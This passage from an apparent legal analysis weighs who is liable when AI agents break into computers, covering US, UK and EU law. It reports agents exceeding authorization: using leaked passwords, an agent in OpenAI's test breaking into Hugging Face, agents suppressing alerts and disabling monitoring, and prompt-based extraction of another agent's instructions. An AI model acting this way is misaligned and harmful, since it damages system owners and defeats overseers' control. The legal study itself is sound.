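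"Should have known" is also a negligence standard, and negligence is seldom enough for a serious federal crime. Hawley defends the idea by comparing agents to products, whose makers should be held responsible if a reckless design shuts down a bank or a hospital's emergency room. But people who sue over a defective product usually want compensation, whereas Murphy has spoken of prison for executives. If the bill kept the CFAA's current penalties, a first conviction for the basic offence could bring up to a year in prison, or up to five if the offender acted for commercial advantage. It would be reasonable to require more than negligence for either penalty.

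The civil part is easier to defend. The CFAA already lets people sue over damage or loss, but only if someone has violated it, so the lack of intent that protects A from prosecution also protects it from B's lawsuit under that act. A lower standard of fault would remove this obstacle if the bill lets victims sue for themselves. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm proposed at the September hearing to let victims sue both developers and deployers of agents.

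According to 葉, the bill would also let both state attorneys general and the U.S. attorney general bring cases against operators and developers. This could matter as much as the new standards of fault, because state officials do not have to share the FBI's priorities or follow the Justice Department's charging policy.

Bailey doubts that amending the CFAA would help, because such a law is supposed to be neutral about technology. That is a sensible objection to a special rule for AI agents, but Congress could meet it by making it a crime to recklessly release a program that breaks into computers, whether or not the program runs on an AI model. That rule would cover both Morris's program and an AI agent.

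Political objections may be harder to overcome. Hawley is at odds with much of his party. At the hearing, Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed competition with China, and the White House prefers to rely on existing liability law. The day before the hearing, the White House announced that AI executives had signed safety commitments, which Trump called "morally binding".

Reports differ on whether the senators have introduced the bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on 1 October that they had, while LaCasse wrote a day later that they planned to. Stanciuc still listed it among the proposals before Congress on 10 October. Even if the bill passes, prosecutors could not use it to convict anyone for the break-ins of summer 2026, because the Constitution bars Congress from criminalizing conduct retroactively.

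## Who pays for the harm?

Even if no prosecutor can convict anyone over the break-in, company B can still sue for its losses. In a civil case, B usually has to show only that its version is more likely than not to be true, and several kinds of claim don't require intent to harm. Suppose the leaked password costs B $1 million (the figures are invented): $400,000 to investigate the intrusion and secure the database, $100,000 to notify customers, and $500,000 in lost profit because some of them leave. If company A had accepted B's terms, B might sue for breach of contract. Otherwise, B needs a claim that doesn't require a contract between them.

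### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, B would have to prove that A owed it a duty of care, that A failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused B's loss. Courts also ask whether a reasonable company would have foreseen this general kind of harm, which is much easier to prove than intent. If a manager at A had read that the agent used leaked passwords at two other suppliers, A would struggle to argue that a third intrusion was unforeseeable, even though the manager might not be convicted of a crime.

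If A's agent had never done this before, B would point to other companies' agents to argue that A should have foreseen the risk. *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Alston & Bird, appeared nine days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. It already treated an agent hacking on its own as inevitable. It advises companies to list the agents they use, limit which systems those agents can reach, and keep logs of prompts and approvals. The firm sells this sort of advice, but a company that took none of these steps would still have trouble explaining why.

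California made the foreseeability argument against OpenAI itself when it sued the company in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the state was singling the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press). That reply may help show that OpenAI was no more careless than its competitors, but it also makes it harder to argue that nobody foresaw the problem. Matching one's competitors is also not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals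 court held tugboat owners responsible for lacking working radios, although most of the industry did without them.

To decide which precautions are reasonable, American judges sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent:

cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the loss

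A could have installed a filter that lets its agent enter only passwords A has issued to it. Suppose the filter costs $5,000 a year and would remove a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss. The expected loss is $10,000, so A was negligent to go without the filter. If the chance were 0.1%, the expected loss would be $1,000 and A would not have been negligent. Nobody has good figures for this probability in commercial use, so a court would rely on expert witnesses and how obvious the precaution seems.

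B's biggest difficulty may be that its $1 million loss is purely financial, meaning that it did not result from injury to a person or physical damage to property. American courts often refuse to award damages in negligence for such losses. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court rejected negligence claims by local businesses that had lost income after a gas leak drove residents from the area. B could argue that it was not a bystander, since A's agent entered its database, and that courts recognize exceptions. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's highest court let employees sue their employer for negligence after hackers stole their personal data, even though their losses were financial. But the employer had collected those data itself, whereas A and B were strangers bargaining with each other.

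### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

If a human purchasing clerk had used the leaked password, A would probably be liable to B even if it had trained and supervised the clerk well. Under respondeat superior, employers pay for the torts their employees commit in the course of their work, and the clerk would have been trying to get A a better deal.

B cannot simply treat the AI agent like the clerk, because in law an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control. The agent owes the principal loyalty and can be sued for its own wrongs. Software cannot agree to anything in this sense or pay damages. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

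Respondeat superior also faces an obstacle much like the one in criminal law. It applies only when the employee has committed a tort, as LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out, and an AI agent has no legal duties to breach. LawAI, a legal research institute, also warns that courts which pretend an AI system is human may overlook how much the two differ. As its title suggests, the article's remedy is to give AI agents real legal duties. Breaching one would then supply the required tort, but only legislators could easily create such duties, and someone other than the agent would still have to pay.

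Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who teach law at Yale, propose a simpler solution in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They argue that courts should apply objective standards to AI systems, as they often do to people, instead of searching for the systems' intentions. A court would either infer an intention from conduct or ask whether the conduct was reasonable. The people and companies that design and deploy the system would be responsible. Ayres and Balkin's guiding idea is that nobody should get a lighter duty of care by replacing a human with a machine.

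A court could apply this idea to A in two ways. If it judged the agent's conduct, A would lose, because a reasonable clerk doesn't log in to a supplier's customer database with a password the supplier accidentally revealed. If it judged A's conduct in choosing and supervising the agent, A could still win by showing that it had been careful. Only the first approach matches what happens with a human clerk. In their defamation and copyright examples, Ayres and Balkin look mostly at the precautions companies took, which is closer to the second approach.

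### California's AB 316

In California, A could not avoid liability solely by arguing that its agent acted autonomously. AB 316, a state statute in effect since January 2026, generally prevents companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on that defence, according to Alston & Bird.

The statute doesn't create a new claim, so B must still prove negligence or some other existing claim. A can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and argue that others are responsible for part of the harm. A can no longer defend itself by saying that the agent chose to use the password, but it can still argue that no reasonable company would have expected an agent to do that. Much of the same evidence would support both arguments, so judges will have to stop defendants from presenting the barred defence as the permitted one.

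For a company like A, AB 316 probably matters less than its sponsors hoped, because American courts had shown little sign of accepting the defence it bars. It may matter more to developers, who could otherwise argue that a model's own decision broke the chain of causation between their work and the harm.

### Product liability

B could also sue the developer of A's model, claiming that the model was a defective product. Injured strangers can bring such claims as well as buyers. B would have to prove that the model was a product, that it was defective when it left the developer, and that the defect caused the harm. Lawyers call this strict liability because, in principle, it doesn't matter how careful the maker was. But for a faulty design, many states require proof that the maker could have used a reasonable alternative design, so the parties would repeat much of the argument about precautions.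 B might propose a model trained never to use credentials that its operator hadn't given it, and would need an expert to testify that such training works.

Courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* finds that courts are beginning to treat AI systems as products, and cites *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a judge let a product liability claim over a chatbot go forward. It also explains that product liability law fits AI systems poorly because a system may change after release and several companies shape how it behaves. The European Union has settled whether software is a product by listing it as one in its new product liability directive.

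In the United States, the proposed AI LEAD Act would do something similar. Its text, published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, states that AI systems are products. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the bill would allow claims against developers for design defects, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and unreasonably dangerous defects. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act would impose a duty of care on deployers as well as developers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

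Existing product liability law would help B only modestly, because it mainly compensates for injuries and property damage, and B has suffered neither unless a court counts data as property. It would have helped Hugging Face even less, because it generally applies to things a company sells or distributes, and the model behind most of that attack was an internal research model.

### The CFAA's civil claim

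Under the CFAA, B would have two years to sue for damages and a court order to stop. The cost of its investigation alone would exceed the $5,000 of loss that most business claims require, but the act's definition of loss limits what B can recover. Response costs count, including the $400,000 and probably the $100,000 for notifying customers. Lost revenue counts only if it results from an interruption of service, and B's database never stopped working. B would therefore have a good argument for recovering about $500,000, but a poor one for recovering the profit it lost when customers left.

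As in a prosecution, B must also prove that the access was intentional. B could therefore succeed against a manager who told the agent to use any leaked password, but not where nobody foresaw the break-in. Suing the developer under the federal hacking statute would be even harder, because Congress amended it in 2001 to exclude civil claims for the negligent design or manufacture of software. B can still bring such a claim under state law.

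If nobody intended the access, B can sue only for negligence, against A and perhaps the developer. Its chances depend heavily on whether the court will compensate a financial loss.

### Dividing a $1 million loss

Suppose the court allows the negligence claim and finds several parties careless. Under comparative fault, the jury gives each of them a percentage of the blame. The shares below are illustrative, and a jury could easily choose different ones.

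A pays for 50% of the harm, because it ran an agent unsupervised with no limit on which passwords it could use. The developer pays for 20%, because it knew from tests that its models used leaked credentials and did not warn its customers. B pays for 30%, because it gave a password to a sales agent that talks to strangers. The employee who asked for the best price pays nothing. If the employee had been careless, A would normally be liable as the employer.

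In states such as California and New York, B therefore recovers $700,000 and bears the other $300,000, because those states reduce a claimant's damages by its share of the fault, however large. Most states bar the claim once the claimant's share reaches 50% or, in some of them, exceeds 50%. In Virginia and a few other states, a claimant with any fault usually recovers nothing, so B would bear the full $1 million because it handled one password carelessly.

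A contract between A and the developer can also change who ends up paying. In an indemnity clause, one party promises to cover the other's liability to outsiders. The table compares three arrangements.

| Party | Share of fault | No indemnity | A indemnifies the developer in full | Developer indemnifies A up to $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (operator) | 50% | $500,000 | $700,000 | $400,000 |
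| Developer | 20% | $200,000 | $0 | $300,000 |
| B (target) | 30% | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |

The contract doesn't change B's position, because B never signed it, but it does change the developer's reasons to be careful. If A covers everything, the developer loses nothing when its model uses a stolen password, even though only the developer can retrain the model. A small company that clicks through a large developer's terms may agree to cover everything without noticing.

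LawAI recommends that Congress consider limiting powerful developers' ability to avoid responsibility through indemnities. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, goes further and voids contracts between businesses that shift a frontier developer's liability to others. In the example, that would shift $200,000 of the cost back to the developer. A narrower rule might be better, since a large operator that removes a model's safeguards could reasonably agree to pay for the consequences.

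The example also assumes that everyone can pay. If A is bankrupt, how much B recovers depends on whether liability is joint and several, meaning that B can collect the whole award from any one defendant. California keeps that rule for economic losses, so the developer would owe B $700,000 and have a nearly worthless claim against A. Where each defendant owes only its own share, B would get $200,000. LawAI and the Future of Life Institute favour joint and several liability for AI harms. This rule protects victims, but it may lead claimants to add the richest company to every lawsuit, even when that company's share of the blame is small.

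B's 30% share could also be disputed. Courts have traditionally refused to reduce damages for a victim's carelessness when the defendant acted on purpose. If the manager had ordered the agent to use the password, B might recover the full amount, which is $300,000 more than it would get when nobody at A meant to break in. B might recover some of its 30% from the company that supplied its sales agent, if that company had promised that the agent would keep secrets.

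### What victims and governments have done

Hugging Face had the clearest claim but did not sue. In July 2026 its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release complete records of what its models had done and to commit $100 million in computing power to researchers building security tools, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). Neither request was for compensation. The company had incurred costs, since its analysis of the attack covered more than 17,000 actions, but it may have expected to gain more from the records than from years in court.

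A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), has sued instead. On 29 September it asked a California court to forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers, or causing others to be accessed, without authorization. LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI calls the case meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

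LASST, which was not hacked, relies on California's Unfair Competition Law. The law lets an organization that has lost money or property sue over another's unlawful business practices. LASST argues that it meets this requirement because it had to divert work and resources to the incident, and California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. However, private claimants cannot get damages under this law, so nobody would be compensated for the attack even if LASST won completely.

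California's own suit is mostly about OpenAI's future conduct. It accuses the company of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, an old doctrine that states have used against polluters and opioid makers. *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent* (Farrell, 2026) reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, wants the court to order changes and take away money that OpenAI made from the risky parts of its business. Boone adds that the complaint cites OpenAI's October report that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. That report came too late to prove that OpenAI should have foreseen the July attack, but it could count against the company if there is another one.

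The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so it could have a case against a company that promised strict testing and did not do it. But since *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the agency has had much less power to make companies pay money back, and it exists to protect consumers, not a supplier whose database an agent has opened.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former AI adviser David Sacks support the White House's preference for existing liability law, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). But Eastland also finds few precedents on who pays for damage by rogue agents or how careful companies must be. Courts set precedents when victims sue and don't settle, so if companies like Hugging Face prefer to negotiate, courts may take many years to set the rules this policy depends on.

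On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act (press release, Targeted News Service). It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm their agents cause (Nicholas Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). This would help B, which has no contract with the developer of A's model. The Hawley and Murphy bill, by contrast, would also cover operators and add criminal liability. Trahan's draft is open for comment, so its details may change.

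Whether a winning claimant gets paid often depends on insurance, and insurers have been wary of AI risks. Standard American general liability policies cover damage to tangible property but don't count electronic data as tangible property, so A's policy might never have covered B's loss. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard forms for the industry, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI. W. R. Berkley, a large insurer, drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors' liability and professional mistakes. Some specialists see a market, and in 2025 Armilla began selling cover through Lloyd's of London for AI systems that fail to perform as promised. A would need to check whether its cyber policy pays when A's own agent is the intruder, because many companies buy such policies to cover intrusions into their own systems.

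### Strict liability or negligence

Under strict liability, A would pay for B's loss however careful A had been. One argument for this rule is that negligence can be hard for B to prove. B has to identify a precaution that A or the developer missed, but B sees only the intrusion, while A and the developer hold the logs, the test results and the memos about safeguards. For a new technology, there may also be no agreed list of precautions.

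Strict liability also affects how much companies use agents, as the economist Steven Shavell showed for risky activities in general. Suppose that, after every reasonable precaution, each negotiation still carries a one-in-a-million chance of a $1 million intrusion, so the expected harm is $1 per negotiation. Under negligence, A pays none of this and will run any negotiation that earns more than its computing cost. Under strict liability, A has to count that dollar as its own cost, so it drops negotiations that earn less than $1 after computing costs. Strict liability would also give developers a reason to look for precautions that no court has yet considered. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) makes the same general point about testing and protection before release.

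American law imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, and for keeping wild animals. Gabriel Weil, who warned that some agents' crimes may have no culprit, has argued for treating the training and deployment of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous. The comparison is persuasive for a test like OpenAI's, in which a developer lowers the safeguards of a model that is very good at hacking and tells it to attack software. It is much weaker for A, because courts usually exclude activities in common use, and buying office supplies with an agent is quickly becoming common.

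A negligence rule has the advantage of rewarding care. If A must pay the same whether or not it installs the password filter, it will still install one that saves money overall, but good practice will no longer protect it from liability. Small companies may find that risk hard to insure. *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compares liability for AI agents with immunity granted in exchange for audits and transparency. Immunity would give companies certainty, but B would bear the loss from an intrusion that an auditor failed to anticipate.

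Strict liability also does not define what counts as a wrong. A's 2,000 questions about price may cost B more over the years than the break-in, but nobody proposes that buyers compensate suppliers for bargaining well. A court would still have to establish that A's agent did something it had no right to do before it could ignore how careful A had been.

That favours a fairly narrow rule. When an agent gets past a password or another access control without the owner's permission, its operator could be strictly liable for the cost of investigation and repair, with a reduction if the owner left the password exposed. The same rule could apply to developers when they test hacking abilities with safeguards lowered. Negligence and contract law seem better suited to misleading messages, heavy querying and bad bargains, where people still disagree about what is allowed. Under this rule, A would owe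 B most of the $500,000 B spent on the response, even in the version where nobody at A did anything wrong. B would have to prove fault to recover the profit it lost when its customers left.

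## How do British and European rules differ?

If company B were in Britain, company A's attempts to obtain B's data by prompting its AI agent would be easier to treat as hacking than under American law, because the British offence depends on the owner's consent and doesn't require getting past a security measure. If B were in the European Union, the answer would depend on the member state. EU law requires members to punish only access that gets past a security measure, but some also punish access that doesn't.

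### The Computer Misuse Act

Section 1 of the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data. The intended access must be unauthorized, and the person must know this at the time. Almost anything a computer does is a function, including rejecting a password, so a failed attempt can be a complete offence. Unlike the basic CFAA offence, the section 1 offence does not require anyone to have obtained information.

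Under section 17 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, access is unauthorized if the person is not entitled to control "access of the kind in question" and lacks consent from anyone who is. In the *Allison* extradition case (1999), an American Express employee was allowed to open the customer accounts assigned to her, but she opened others and passed on details that an accomplice used to forge cards. The House of Lords held that permission to see some accounts did not cover other accounts of the same sort.

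A's attempt to extract the instructions given to B's agent fits this offence better than it fits the CFAA. The message makes B's system do something, the instructions are data, and B never agreed to show them to buyers. An English court would only need to find that B had not consented, and the model's refusal is fairly good evidence of that. The court would not have to decide whether the refusal is a closed gate. A could still argue that a company which invites questions consents to whatever its agent answers. That argument is somewhat reasonable, because otherwise many people who tease chatbots would risk prosecution.

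The knowledge requirement protects most of those people, as well as A itself if nobody at A foresaw the intrusion. British prosecutors then face much the same gap that American prosecutors face under the CFAA's intent requirement.

The current version of the UK's Section 3 offence covers impairing a computer recklessly as well as intentionally. It also treats causing an act as doing it, so it can apply to an operator whose agent does the work. But the operator must know that the act is unauthorized, and recklessness about permission is not enough.

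### The flooded mail server

The High Court's *Director of Public Prosecutions v Lennon* (2006) is the leading decision on how far an open channel implies consent. David Lennon was 16 when the insurer Domestic & General dismissed him. In January 2004 he started a program that sent the company emails until somebody stopped it. Most appeared to come from its human resources manager, and each copied in other employees, which turned about half a million messages into roughly five million.

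Lennon's lawyer argued that a mail server exists to receive email, so the company had consented to each message and therefore to all of them. The trial judge dismissed the case, but the High Court reversed that decision. Mr Justice Jack compared the server's owner to a householder, who lets visitors walk up the path but does not consent to a burglar doing so, or to "having his letter box choked with rubbish". He considered Lennon's conduct as a whole instead of email by email, and ruled that the owner's implied consent did not cover messages sent to interrupt the system rather than to communicate with the owner. Lennon later pleaded guilty and received a curfew, according to Pinsent Masons' *Denial of service attacker sentenced to curfew*.

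Company A's 2,000 price queries are a much weaker case than Lennon's emails. If Lennon's flood lasted three days, it averaged more than a thousand emails a minute, while A's agent sent eight queries a minute. A was also using its agent to get answers, so the agent was communicating with B in the ordinary sense. The second judge, Lord Justice Keene, distinguished emails that the recipient merely doesn't want from a quantity likely to overwhelm the server. He thought an owner who had not blocked the merely unwanted emails might be taken to have consented to them.

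One test in Jack's judgment is less favourable to A. To decide whether Lennon knew he lacked permission, Jack suggested considering what answer Lennon would have expected if he had asked first. B would gladly let A ask for a price, but would probably refuse a request to send 2,000 variations to work out the lowest price B would accept. Even so, section 3 would apply only if A also intended to impair B's system or was reckless about doing so, and eight queries a minute should not impair a commercial sales agent. Section 1 also fits poorly, because A infers B's limit from a pattern of refusals and may never see the stored figure.

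In *Lennon*, Jack also found no implied consent to malicious emails sent in the manager's name, though he thought a joke email under a false name might be different. If A's manipulative text pretended to come from B's sales manager, that would count against A. *Lennon* has little bearing on the invented offer from a rival supplier, because that is a lie about the market told by a buyer that B knows to be a buyer.

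### A defence for security researchers

Good motives are no defence under the Computer Misuse Act. In 2005 a London court convicted Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant who had donated through a tsunami appeal's website, come to suspect the site was fake, and tested it by slightly altering a web address. The judge expressed regret at convicting him.

UK security minister Dan Jarvis pledged in December 2025 to give researchers a statutory defence under the Computer Misuse Act. DLA Piper's *UK* (2026), a law firm's summary of the May 2026 King's Speech, confirms that ministers intend to update the act, but the proposed defence is narrower than researchers had hoped. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, based on unnamed people briefed on the proposals, reports that the defence would cover only scanning of internet-connected systems. Researchers would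 have to stop as soon as they found a weakness, before confirming that it was real. They would also need to be British nationals with a particular professional accreditation, which about 300 people hold.

Accredited researchers would have to run the tests personally and could not direct others to do so. The Record notes that nobody has addressed whether work by an AI system could qualify. If starting an agent does not count as testing personally, the defence would exclude a tool that much of the industry already uses. CodeWall's test of McKinsey's platform would not qualify for the defence either way, because its agent exploited the flaw and read the data it exposed.

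These terms may change. The Home Office said it was still refining the proposal. The National Security Bill, which is due to contain the reform, was still forthcoming in July 2026, according to the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform*.

### General principles for agents' crimes

In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) point out that UK law often makes liability depend on what somebody expected, knew or intended. To fix the gap in knowledge and intent directly, they recommend clear general principles of criminal liability for cases involving agents, instead of amending the Computer Misuse Act, the Fraud Act and dozens of other statutes separately.

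The purchase from B shows why this is attractive. The invented offer falls under the Fraud Act and the leaked password under the Computer Misuse Act, but both raise the same problem of how to treat an agent whose operator knew nothing. The American bill from Hawley and Murphy would cover only hacking. Ritchie and colleagues do not say what the principles should be, and choosing them is hard. If the law treated operators as knowing whatever their agents' logs contain, many careless people would be guilty of serious crimes. Requiring recklessness would be fairer, but might still leave no one guilty of B's unforeseen break-in.

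### Europe's security measures

The Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime drawn up by the Council of Europe, requires its members to criminalize intentional access to a computer "without right". Each country may add conditions, such as requiring that the intruder breached a security measure or had a dishonest purpose. Both the United Kingdom and the United States have joined, so the treaty is loose enough to accommodate the British consent test and the American dispute over gates.

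The European Union's *Directive 2013/40/EU* (2013) sets a common minimum for all member states except Denmark, which is excluded according to Statewatch's *Attacks on information systems (1)*. Article 3, *Illegal access to information systems*, requires them to punish intentional access without right "where committed by infringing a security measure", at least when the case is not minor. The preamble adds that breaking a website's terms of service should not be the sole basis for a prosecution. American courts took a similar position in *Sandvig* and *Van Buren*.

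The condition about security measures matters for agents because they often find systems with no real barrier. OpenAI's agents do not seem to have infringed any security measure by posting on DSEWiki, which let visitors edit its pages. Even CodeWall could argue that it infringed none, since its agent got into McKinsey's Lilli without a login, but a court might well count the protections that the agent's injected commands bypassed as a security measure.

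EU member states may punish more than the EU minimum, and their laws differ. German law protects data that the owner has specially secured against access. French law punishes anyone who fraudulently enters a system or stays in it, and doesn't mention security. The French blogger Olivier Laurelli found thousands of a health agency's documents through Google because the agency had misconfigured its server. The courts acquitted him of entering unlawfully but fined him €3,000 for staying, because he had seen a login page and realized that the area was meant to be private. France's highest court upheld the conviction in 2015. An agent that notes in its reasoning that it probably shouldn't be in a system, but stays, behaves much as Laurelli did. To convict anyone, though, a French court would still need to find a person who knew that the agent shouldn't be there.

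A leaked password still counts as a security measure, at least in Germany. In 2024 a court in Jülich fined a programmer €3,000 for opening a software company's database with a password he had found, in readable form, inside the company's program while investigating a fault for one of its customers. The court rejected his argument, in effect, that a password anybody could read protected nothing. A manager at A who tells an agent to use whatever B exposes could therefore face legal trouble there.

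Whether a chatbot's refusal counts as a security measure is as uncertain in Europe as in America. The 2,000 queries are easier to assess. European Union rules on system interference can apply even without a barrier, but only if someone seriously hindered or interrupted the system on purpose, and A did neither.

The directive also makes a company liable when poor supervision allows "a person under its authority" to commit one of these offences for the company's benefit. A's failure to supervise its agent's negotiation seems to fit this rule, but an AI agent is not a person, so a prosecutor would have to stretch the word "person" to cover the agent or first find a human offender.

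### Exemptions for researchers

Portugal changed its cybercrime law in December 2025 to exempt researchers who look for vulnerabilities without the owner's consent. They must act only to improve security, do no more than is needed to find the flaw, and report it at once to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre. They may not seek any financial benefit beyond their normal pay. The law bans phishing, password theft and attacks that overload a system, and it gives researchers ten days after the flaw is repaired to delete any data they obtained. Belgium has had a similar exemption since 2023, which also forbids researchers to publish without the national centre's agreement. The Netherlands relies mainly on prosecutors' guidelines.

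These rules are far more useful to researchers than the British proposal because they allow them to prove that a flaw exists. CodeWall would still have had trouble in Portugal, because its agent read individual employees' search histories, which goes beyond finding the flaw, and its public account also served as an advertisement. An operator relying on the Portuguese exemption would have to build its limits into the agent beforehand, since the operator could lose its protection if the agent tried a leaked password on its own initiative.

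British companies told The Record that Germany, France, the Netherlands and Belgium all have less restrictive laws. This is clearly true of Belgium, but harder to believe of Germany after the Jülich case, in which the programmer had reported the flaw he found.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act is mostly a product safety law and does not regulate whose computers an agent may enter. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most agents are AI systems under the act, but most of the act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. These are safety components of certain products, or systems intended for one of eight listed areas, which include education and the administration of justice but not buying supplies.

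The act calls an operator a deployer. If company A used its agent for something high-risk, such as ranking job applicants, A would have to follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the agent, keep its logs and report serious incidents. These duties don't apply to a purchasing agent. If they did, they would have helped B, because the person overseeing the agent could have seen the leaked password and the logs would have preserved a record of its use. The EU has also postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

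A general-purpose agent is harder to classify. Under draft guidelines the European Commission published in May 2026, such a system counts as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer alone is not enough if the other documents show that people will foreseeably use the system for those purposes. So the provider of A's agent has to be careful about what it advertises, while A's duties depend on what A does with the agent.

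The act also requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. This duty protects people, so it does not require A's agent to identify itself to B's agent.

Developers of the most capable models have heavier obligations. They can meet these by following a voluntary code of practice, which lists four risks they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; hacking; and harmful manipulation. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the code calls for testing models as agents, with tools, and considering whether they might collude with other AI systems. OpenAI's July test, which led to the break-in at Hugging Face, was roughly this type of exercise. Because the rules call for such testing, how safely a developer runs a test matters as much as whether it runs one.

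Whether the act covers such tests is disputed. It exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers think this puts the incidents outside the Commission's authority. The exemption would help OpenAI, because an internal research model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could begin that month.

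There are two decent arguments against applying the exemption. The first is that it does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's servers were real-world systems. OpenAI could answer that it had planned a test inside a sandbox, and that the act defines real-world testing as something a company sets out to do. The second, stronger argument is that developers of the most capable models must manage risks throughout a model's life, which makes little sense if the period before release doesn't count. This argument works for a model the developer later sells, but less well for one it never releases.

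### The new product liability directive

The EU's new product liability directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It holds manufacturers strictly liable for defective software. According to Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, this includes defects caused by missing security updates. The directive also makes defects easier to prove, because a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses.

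Company B can't claim under the directive, because only individuals can. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and any data used professionally, even if the data is also used privately. One of B's customers might have a claim if a defective agent wiped their family photographs. B would have to rely on national law, under which it must usually prove fault. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make such claims against AI companies easier, but abandoned it in 2025.

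B's prospects vary considerably under different national laws. French law lets a victim recover purely financial losses caused by another's fault, so B would avoid its biggest difficulty in an American negligence case. English law is closer to the American rule.

Britain is also considering changes. The Law Commission of England and Wales opened a consultation on 8 October 2026 on its proposal to treat software and AI systems as products. Martin adds that the government promised in its October budget to consult on who should be liable for cyber breaches. This second consultation could matter more to B if it leads to rules that companies as well as consumers can use.

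### When the agents are in different countries

If A is in Ohio and B is in Manchester, both countries' criminal laws may apply. The UK's Computer Misuse Act covers offences with a "significant link" to Britain, whatever the offender's citizenship. For unauthorized access, that link exists if either the accused or the target computer was in the country at the time. The CFAA covers foreign computers that affect American commerce, so American prosecutors could also charge a manager in Ohio who ordered the intrusion.

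If A's agent ran on a rented server in Ireland, that would make little difference to the British case, which depends on where the person and the target were. A bigger problem is that prosecutors must identify a person to accuse before they can establish that person's location.

The differences between these laws still matter for extradition, because countries usually hand over a suspect only if the conduct would be a crime in both places. If a manager in Ohio told an agent to use a leaked password, that would probably be a crime in both Britain and the United States. If the manager had only told it to coax out B's instructions, Britain might have an arguable case under its consent test, but an American judge could find that access was not blocked and refuse the request.

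For B's lawsuit, a court does have to choose which country's law to apply. Courts in Britain and the EU normally decide a claim for a civil wrong under the law of the country where the direct damage occurred. For B that is most likely England, though if B kept its database in Frankfurt, A could argue for German law. American courts more often weigh the connections to each place. A contract is governed by whatever law the parties chose, so B can settle much of this in advance by requiring A to accept terms that specify English law. Without such a clause, British and EU courts generally apply the law of the seller's country to a sale of goods, which again favours B.

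If B wins, it must then collect the damages. Britain and the EU have joined a 2019 Hague convention under which their courts enforce many of each other's civil judgments, but the United States has signed the convention without ratifying it. If B won in Manchester and A had no assets in Britain, B would have to ask an Ohio court to recognize the judgment. A would probably argue that the English court had no power over a company whose only presence in England was a few thousand messages from its software.

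## What can agent protocols say about permission?

Company B would have a simpler case in any country if it had published rules that company A's agent could read, and if that agent had shown who sent it. Agent protocols already let an agent describe itself, prove that it holds a certain key, and carry a limited permission from a system's owner. It is much harder to find a protocol that would let B allow buyers to ask about prices but forbid them to ask 2,000 times or test B's model.

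### The agent card

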